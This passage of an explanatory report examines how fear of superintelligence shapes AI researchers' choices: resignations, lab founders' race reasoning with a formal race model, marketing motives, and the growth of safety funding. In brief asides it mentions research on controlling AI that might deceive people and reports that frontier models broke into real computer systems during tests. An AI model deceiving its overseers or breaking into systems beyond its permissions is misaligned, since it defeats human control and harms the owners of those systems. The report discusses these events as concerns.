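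Coxon described a less hopeful mood among the many colleagues he consulted before resigning. He told Booth that most agreed the risks were serious but had accepted that the race was happening and that the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. He told *New York Magazine* that staying can also be a way of coping with powerlessness, because watching the next model being trained makes a person feel involved and a little safer.

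Coxon's account and Marks's can both be true of different people. Neither man surveyed the staff, and each had a reason to make his own choice look sensible, since Coxon had just decided to leave and Marks to stay.

### What former employees said

*New York Magazine* interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including Coxon and Kokotajlo. They had left in different years, some because they feared losing control of the technology and others because they objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about a painful transition for workers. She thought people overlooked this danger because they argued about either present harms, such as bias, or extinction.

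Many of those who left had known about the danger before they joined, and some had joined because of it. They left after losing trust in the companies and the people who ran them. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, working for part of that time on controlling superintelligence, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, both companies concluded that they should keep building, OpenAI by emphasising AI's benefits and playing down the most extreme risks, and Anthropic by emphasising the risks and portraying its competitors as irresponsible.

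Kokotajlo used the term moral debt for the companies' plan to gain power now and use it for good later. They gained that power by advancing the technology they considered dangerous, and they could put off the good deeds for as long as they had rivals. He had tried to change OpenAI from inside, but he found that its leaders were good at listening and agreeing and then did nothing.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for a dozen OpenAI model releases, also left recently over how the company managed danger. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that his team went from one launch to the next with hardly any time to consider deeper changes. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. His argument would apply to other catastrophes as well as to superintelligence.

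Alexander Turner, who studied whether stories about rebellious AI teach models to rebel, resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 and later said he had concerns similar to Coxon's (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*). There may be many more little-known cases like his, but ordinary turnover is far larger than any plausible number of them. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, found in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Most of those who had left gave no public explanation. OpenAI's engineers were also eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. If concern about safety explains part of that difference, its main effect has been to move researchers between frontier labs.

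### Students who stay away

People who never enter AI research leave even less evidence. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AGI. Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, said she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate". She took a job at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people. Fear led these students to give up their degrees and start working in AI sooner.

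Student surveys provide more evidence about fear of job loss than about fear of extinction. In a 2024 survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, half were concerned that AI would harm their job prospects. A student with that worry might avoid programming without fearing superintelligence, or might study AI to stay employable.

Enrolment figures suggest that the second response is common. The number of computer science students at the University of California fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, which press reports mostly attributed to a poor job market for young programmers. San Diego, the only campus with a new AI degree, did not see a decline. At MIT, a degree in AI and decision-making, introduced in 2022, is now the second most popular. Fear has surely turned some students away from AI, but enrolment totals cannot show how many because so many others are choosing it.

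A better test would be to follow students who seriously considered AI research and ask those who chose another field why they did. No large survey seems to have done this. Such a study would need to separate the fear that AI will make a career pointless from the fear of contributing to a catastrophe, because better job prospects would relieve only the first.

### What a departure costs a lab

Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers. One leaves, and the replacement is 90% as productive. The lab loses a tenth of one person's work, or 0.01% of its output. Over a year, that equals about 53 minutes of the whole lab's work. If the job stays vacant for three months first, the loss that year is 0.0325%, or just under three hours of the lab's work.

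The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Who leaves | Assumptions | Output lost | Equivalent time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equal researchers | Replacement is 90% as productive | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 300 of the 1,000 | Lab fills half the posts, with people 70% as productive | 19.5% | 71 days |
| One scarce specialist | Specialist provides 5% of output; replacement is half as productive | 2.5% | 9 days |
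| One of 1,000 where AI does 90% of the research | Replacement is 90% as productive | 0.001% | 5 minutes |

In the mass departure, 150 posts go unfilled, and the weaker replacements are equivalent to losing another 45 people. This would slow progress by less than 19.5%, since research also depends on computing power. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery would drop by about 10%, and a year's progress would take roughly thirteen and a half months. The industry as a whole would lose much less if most of the 300 joined a competitor.

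The departure of ten scarce specialists could matter more than that of several hundred ordinary researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition in 2025 pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much for people they could easily replace, although they may be paying partly to keep these researchers away from rivals.

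The last row of the table is based on the assumption that people and AI systems contribute separately, so if people do only a tenth of the work, each departure matters a tenth as much. If AI does 26% of the research, as Anthropic estimated for August, the loss falls only from 0.01% to 0.0074%. But if AI agents still need people to choose problems and catch mistakes, a resignation could leave hundreds of agents without direction, and the loss would be larger. Coxon expected models to stop needing that direction soon. If he is right, researchers who leave to slow a lab will have more effect now than later.

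All these figures measure total output, but a departure mostly reduces the kind of work the person did. When nearly half of OpenAI's long-term risk staff left in 2024, the company lost safety research. Its capabilities research did not depend on them, and might have gone faster with fewer people raising objections. Coxon had been making models more capable, so his resignation at least reduced capabilities research, if only slightly.

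### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, published an open letter on 8 October 2026 to the researchers he had trained or influenced. He told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave frontier AI companies (*Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, 2026).

He began with his own mistake, which was to play down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to in order to continue the work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he could no longer believe this, and he turned to reducing the risks.

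Bengio accepted that people inside the labs have more information and resources to do good. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with a company's main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the race argument because, he said, no country or company is ready to build such AI safely, so it matters less who gets there first. His non-profit, LawZero, offered researchers another place to work, which gave him an interest in persuading them to move.

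His confession shows that a brilliant scientist can misjudge a danger for years because he wants to keep working. Researchers who stay should take that seriously, especially if they are well paid, but his confession cannot show that any particular one of them is fooling themselves. People who have left also have a motive to believe that leaving did some good.

The main objection to Bengio's advice is that it would remove the most careful people. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would refuse to take part in a reckless training run. If half of those 200 follow his advice, and only 10% of their replacements would refuse, the lab is left with 110 researchers who would refuse. Its output barely falls, but it loses nearly half of its internal opposition. The objection is strongest for people like Marks, who work on safety, and weakest for somebody in Coxon's old job, whose daily work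 advances the technology even if they raise concerns.

The strength of the objection depends on how much the opposition can achieve. Curi reports that OpenAI staff helped move the company from resisting regulation to backing bills on transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Executives were also adapting to public anger about AI, so staff pressure was not the only cause. These decisions concerned politics and did not stop OpenAI from training a more powerful model.

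The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. OpenAI employees demonstrated this in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within five days of his dismissal. Nobody has organised a threat of that size over safety. If many hard-to-replace researchers jointly threatened to leave unless a lab changed course, they could affect it more than by resigning one at a time, and they would keep their influence if the company gave way.

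### The effect of the warning itself

A resignation can also influence people who never worked at the lab, regardless of who fills the job. Leike's post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's drew 159 million, by Newton's count. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

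Even a very small chance of changing a major decision could outweigh the loss of one researcher. If a public resignation has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a lab delay its next model by six weeks, the expected delay is about an hour, slightly more than the 53 minutes in the first calculation. Nobody knows the real probability. A resignation could also speed up development, for instance if the warning convinces a government that it must build superintelligence before a rival does.

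It is hard to tell what Coxon's warning caused. Four days after it, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman were urging the industry to slow down. But OpenAI's leaders had published warnings of their own the weekend before Coxon resigned, and Sanders and Casar had announced their bill on 3 September. The break-ins by AI agents had already alarmed Congress. Coxon may have hastened or strengthened a response that was coming anyway.

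Lichtenberg suggests that the timing mattered more than the argument, which more senior people had made before. By September most Americans opposed data centres in their area, so more people were willing to believe bad things about the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's audience was roughly 26 times the size of Leike's, and stronger evidence does not explain a difference that large. The next researcher to resign may have less effect because the public will already know the argument.

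Warnings can also attract researchers. Newton observes that Anthropic's sense of doom draws talented people to the company and gives them a purpose more often than it drives them away. Hubinger kept his job, and his reply to Coxon drew 41 million views, a far larger audience than Leike or Sharma reached by resigning. He had been giving much the same warning since at least 2022, but millions of people read it only because a colleague resigned.

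## Researchers who build advanced AI because they fear it

Some of the people most afraid of superintelligence founded the companies that are now trying to build it. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind a year before he called AI the greatest risk of the century. Sam Altman called it a threat to humanity's existence months before he co-founded OpenAI. Much of what they wrote at the time survives, including private emails, so their motives are easier to check than those of most people who join a lab.

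### DeepMind

On Halloween 2009 Legg, then a researcher at University College London, ended a talk to about 50 people with a frightening forecast, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s powerful computers would be cheap, researchers would have good algorithms for deep learning, and neuroscientists would understand how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then try to build AGI modelled on the brain, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers. A program that was nearly as capable as a person on a desktop computer might suddenly become superintelligent on a machine a thousand times faster. Legg did not expect anyone to have by then a practical theory of how to make such a program safe.

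Wood could think of two responses. People could move AI research towards safety, which seemed very hard because so many independent groups were working on it, or they could hope that AGI would take longer, which seemed reckless. Legg instead founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI.

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2028. Asked about the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He ranked AI as the century's top risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem in working out how to make AI safe before building it, because nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He also worried that if the danger became widely accepted late, companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

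Legg told TIME in 2023 that he first predicted the date after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and that he took the prediction seriously enough to go back to university for a doctorate in AI. Kurzweil's ideas alarmed Bill Joy, who concluded that technologists should consider giving up some research.

At DeepMind, Legg brought up the risks of AGI in job interviews, partly to see how candidates reacted, and many found the subject "completely bonkers". He also led the company's technical work on AGI safety. In 2023 he gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended.

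Fear was present at DeepMind from the start, but it was not the only motive and may not have been the main one. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis (*Book review*), he wanted to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein had. He also identified with Ender Wiggin, a boy commander in a science fiction novel who plays a decisive part in a conflict between two intelligent species. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale (*Superintelligence FAQ*), which suggests they took the danger seriously even with a large payment at stake.

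### OpenAI

In early 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a two-part essay on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His reasoning followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he recommended.

Altman called for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor the leading projects, fund safety research and require safeguards, such as human approval for each round of self-improvement. Ideally, the rules would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". He did not propose to build the machine himself. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, among others, for reading drafts.

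On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Elon Musk an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. He still promised to support regulation, but he now wanted to build AI as well.

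Altman was seeking support from a rich backer known to fear AI, so he had a reason to sound worried. But he had published writing about the same fear months earlier, when it could not have been a pitch for OpenAI.

The founders' later emails are mostly about who would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he saw as its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and objected to a company structure that could have made Musk the dictator. This fear is closer to fear of misuse than to fear of AI acting against people. It is also a stronger reason to build, because someone who fears a rival's power would still fear it if the rival's AI were safe.

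Fear of DeepMind also raised researchers' pay at OpenAI. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay. The founding team had offers of $175,000 a year, and OpenAI added $100,000 the day after the launch. Two months later, Musk approved even higher offers, warning that OpenAI would otherwise get "whipped by Deepmind".

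In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But the charter also gave OpenAI a reason to race, saying it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

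### Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about AI would train some of the most capable models. Its main reason is that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of this research involves retraining a model or examining its internal workings.

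Anthropic built its business plan around the chicken-and-egg problem that Legg described. It acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and said that it generally did not publish capabilities research for this reason. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until other companies' products had nearly caught up.

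Anthropic also said that if safety proved almost impossible, it would gather evidence and warn others. In a slightly less hopeless case, it might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". It said people should act as though they might be in such a situation until they had enough evidence that they were not.

Anthropic's founders had already shown how hard it is to separate the two kinds of research. At OpenAI, they had worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and had led the training of GPT-3. They wrote that they did this partly because AI systems that could read and write would make it easier to experiment with teaching AI human values. Competitors also learned from this work that spending more on computing would produce better models.

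In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that each of these labs had set out to be safer than the one before. OpenAI's founders thought DeepMind was not careful enough, and Anthropic's founders thought the same of OpenAI. Musk, who had talked about existential risk since 2012, went on to found xAI, so worry about one AGI project had led to there being at least four.

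### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument can justify founding a lab only if these claims are all true:

- Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever the worried person does.
- Whoever builds it first will largely determine how things turn out.
- The worried person's lab would be more careful than the lab it beats.
- The extra competition does less harm than the extra care does good.

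Altman offered no evidence in his email that AI was unstoppable. The best evidence since then comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want to stop it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But that estimate describes the world after a decade of racing. In his 2015 essay, Altman thought American companies had such a "huge head start" that a little regulation would not lose them the lead. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, a ten-year delay would give safety researchers ten more years to work.

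The claim that the first builder determines the outcome assumes that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive and lasting lead. Without that lead, a careless lab could build a dangerous system a year after a careful lab had built a safe one. Bengio goes further, arguing that no company is ready to build superintelligence safely, so it hardly matters which one builds it first.

Every founder believed they would be more careful than their competitors, and they can't all have been right. Outsiders can't easily tell how careful a company is. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests, so any difference in care between the two companies did not prevent the same kind of failure. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, good intentions may reduce the risk only slightly.

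The harm from extra competition is the hardest to estimate. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the following April the company merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. But Google's own researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so similar chatbots would almost certainly have appeared without OpenAI, though probably later.

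A simple calculation shows how these claims fit together. Suppose a rival's project carries a risk *r* of catastrophe and yours would carry a smaller risk *s*. You have a chance *q* of getting there first, and your joining adds *d* to the total risk by making everyone hurry. If you stay out, the risk is *r*. If you join, it is (1 − *q*)*r* + *qs* + *d*. Joining lowers the risk only if

*d* < *q*(*r* − *s*).

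With *r* = 20%, *s* = 10% and *q* = 30%, joining brings the risk to 17% plus *d*, so *d* must stay below 3 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But small changes to them make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Joining helps only if *d* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3 points |
| Your chance of being first is 10% | 1 point |
| Your project's risk is 18% | 0.6 points |
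| After you succeed, there is still a 50% chance that the rival builds its own version | 0.3 points |

In the last row, winning the race leaves a risk of 10% + (90% × 50% × 20%) = 19%. This lowers the risk by one percentage point, and only 30% of the time.

The race argument can also produce too many labs when many groups make this calculation separately, even if they are all honest and calculate correctly. Suppose ten groups consider starting a lab, and none would be more careful than the existing labs. Some overestimate how careful they would be, and others underestimate it. The groups that overestimate it most will start labs, while those that underestimate it will stay out.

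### A model of the race

The calculation above treats each lab's carefulness as fixed, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets the competitors choose how careful to be. Bostrom, whose book Altman admired, was thus warning about races two years before Altman proposed entering one.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's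 success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

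*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability comes to matter more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

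| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information increases the risk of disaster because teams learn when skipping precautions would help them win. A team that learns its capability is low can compensate by dropping precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

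There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If enmity and the importance of capability are both low, teams can be safer knowing one another's capabilities than knowing only their own. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. For five teams with no information about capability, halving enmity (*e*) to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

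Frontier labs today are closest to the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They publish benchmark scores, and in late 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tied on Epoch's index. A tie is the most dangerous position in the model. Secrecy would not be a simple remedy, since Armstrong and colleagues note that it makes trust harder to build and agreements harder to reach as a result.

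The model counts against founding new labs, but it leaves out the founders' main claim, which is that they would be more careful than other labs. It assumes that all teams dislike disaster equally, that there is a single winner, and that there is no government. It does show that how careful a lab is depends partly on competition. A lab that would choose *s* = 0.9 if it were alone might choose much less with a rival close behind, and founders who judge their future behaviour by their present intentions are likely to overestimate how careful they will be.

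### Objections and the labs' replies

The race argument suits the people who make it, because if it is right, the most exciting and best-paid work available to ambitious researchers is also their duty. Hinton has given a simpler explanation, that scientists find the thrill of discovery hard to resist even when they worry about the results. In June 2015, a few weeks after the email to Musk, Altman told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*).

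Greed is a weak explanation for why OpenAI's first employees joined. In an email about pay, Brockman wrote that one founding researcher had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The founding team earned $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's investments. People who accept such a pay cut probably mean what they say about the mission, although fame and interesting problems can also make up for lost salary.

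It is harder to tell whether fear motivates researchers now that staff who believe in the mission can also get rich. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, the software designer Andy Matuschak objects that the essay does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. He also finds no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, though Anthropic did say it hoped that useful safety methods would encourage other developers to invest in safety. Anthropic conceded that it might be "biased by our work on AI development", but the essay does not describe any way for outsiders to correct that bias.

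Another objection is that the prophecy is self-fulfilling. If each company builds advanced AI because it expects the others to, they will all build it. OpenAI's early emails fit this description. Musk's fear of DeepMind led him to pay more for researchers, and Altman heard that DeepMind was bidding for OpenAI's new staff. Scher and colleagues call the labs' position a collective action problem, in which each company would lose by stopping alone even if all would be better off stopping together. They cite Musk's explanation for joining, which is that superintelligence would happen without him.

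The labs can reply that they did not start the competition. Meta and several Chinese companies built powerful models without citing fear of extinction as their reason, and would presumably continue if the worried labs closed. Samuel Marks of Anthropic explained in much the same way why companies keep building. This is a good argument against stopping alone in 2026, but a weaker defence of what the founders did in 2015, when there were far fewer competitors and people who shared their fear ran one of the most serious ones.

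Critics also say that a lab cannot stop once it has begun, because investors, customers and thousands of employees come to depend on its next model. OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival that shares its values is the best test of this claim, but no one has invoked it. Doing so would be difficult because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified, and a company in a race can easily find fault with its competitors.

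In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) compared it with the company's charter and found no mention of stepping aside for another project. Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain what had happened to the charter's promise to step aside. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not formally withdrawn that promise.

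Altman's statement contains a replacement of sorts for the charter's promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Unlike the charter's promise, this plan has no specified trigger. But it could be more realistic, since a company gives up less in a joint pause than by closing its own project to help a rival. Altman also cited GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of excessive caution, because OpenAI had been nervous about releasing it and later decided that the worry was misplaced.

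OpenAI's mission statement has attracted similar criticism. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. According to *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), the 2024 version replaced several sentences with one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter is almost identical to that sentence and also lacks the word "safely", so the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety.

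In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of betraying the mission that had drawn them there, according to Fortune (2025). They objected mainly to the move away from non-profit control, which they had understood as a protection against commercial pressure. Nobody has counted how many employees of frontier labs took their jobs because they feared what others would build, and the number can't be estimated from this brief.

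In 2023 Anthropic said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up the field, but by late 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 was among the most capable models commercially available. Yet that same year, both Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down, which is at least consistent with their having wanted a way out of the race.

### Is talk of extinction marketing?

When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, many people thought it was either a blunder or "fear marketing". According to Axios, Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors.

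Some of the warnings came before there was anything to sell, which suggests that they didn't begin as marketing. Legg's Halloween talk predates DeepMind, and Altman's essay predates OpenAI. Marketing explains the private emails even less well, since Musk was writing to colleagues, not customers, when he said that DeepMind was causing him mental stress. Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings and have no frontier model to sell.

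However, the emails show the founders using their mission to recruit. While they were drafting OpenAI's public announcement, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Altman reported that new employees were laughing off DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman had drafted a public letter on regulation, and in June 2015 he suggested waiting to release it until the new lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it.

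People who sincerely fear AI can still use that fear strategically. Companies choose when to talk about danger and which dangers to stress, as Jeff Wu observed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers and regulators have good reason to discount a company's warning when it ends with advice to trust that company.

Predictions of extinction are probably not good for business overall. They may attract engineers and investors, but they also gave Sanders and Casar an argument for banning the product. Either way, a commercial motive for a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

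### What AI researchers read

Legg read Kurzweil, Altman read Bostrom, and Hassabis saw himself in a character from a novel. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard studied how reading affects less famous researchers by interviewing twenty AI researchers in Britain about the books they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they identify six areas in which literature plays a role: career choice, research focus, community, science communication, thinking about ethics, and imagining future societies.

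*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes a researcher who named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key influence on their decision to specialise in cognitive robotics. The researcher's model was Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist, who is called in when robots behave strangely. Stories about malfunctioning machines may attract readers to the field if the hero is the expert who understands the machines. That would resemble the founders' reasoning that a technology's danger is a reason to take charge of it.

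The effects on research focus were smaller. A researcher in network technology said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made the team think about a cooler interface but had not given them their ideas. Another, who worked on machines that respond to emotion, said Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of how people behave. Dillon warns that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story.

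Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard present the six areas in their pilot study as a starting point for larger studies. A sample of twenty people is too small to show how common any of these influences is. The interviewees were also recalling their own past, and someone who became a roboticist may remember Asimov as more important than he was. Most importantly for the question of fear, all twenty had become AI researchers, so the study could not include anyone whom *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator* had put off the subject.

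## Researchers who move into safety work

In 2015 perhaps 30 people did research on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Ten years later about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, and their funders planned to give much more in 2026 than they had before. Researchers disagree about whether this work has slowed AI down. One of the field's early successes, training from human feedback, also helped turn language models into products.

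### The 2015 letter and the first grants

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. An open letter followed on 11 January, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but also DeepMind's three founders and Eric Horvitz, whose 2009 panel had discussed how to reassure the public. The letter now has 11,251 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

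The letter was easy to sign because it recommends reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and neither mentions extinction nor asks anyone to stop building AI. The version published in the AAAI's own magazine, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), describes a field that ranges from economics and law to computer security. A researcher could move into this field without accepting Bostrom's argument or giving up a conventional career.

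Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a $10 million donation for safety research grants four days after it came out, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. That summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Musk's fear also led him to help found OpenAI that December, and the lab's backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times what he had donated for safety research.

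### Funding

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
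| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The sums exaggerate the growth. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, plans to spend its $1 billion on all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Some funders also give through one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Many of the figures are best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants by November, and its programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Still, funding has clearly grown a lot. Longterm Wiki, a less reliable source, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2023 at about $46 million. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing people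 into the field.

Public fear does not explain most of this growth. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. The money comes mainly from a few rich people who were worried years before most voters were. Some of it depends on the success of AI companies, since the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

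Governments have also started to fund alignment research. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) joined Britain in backing the British-led Alignment Project, which has over £27 million and whose other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

All of this is small compared with overall spending on AI. Even $1.85 billion is 0.7% of the $252 billion that companies invested in AI in 2024, though much of that investment was unrelated to frontier research.

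### The number of safety researchers

The most careful public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, such as policy or advocacy groups. It estimates the full-time staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, but calls the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". The totals are about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, up from 300 and 100 in the same author's 2022 count.

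Part of the increase comes from better counting. In the author's model, non-technical work grows by about 30% a year, which would slightly more than double it in three years, but the second count is five times the first. The 2025 count is probably still too low. One reader noticed that each new edition also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50–100% higher. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The count also leaves out people who work on safety part-time. However, the author had accidentally listed one organisation twice, which raised the count.

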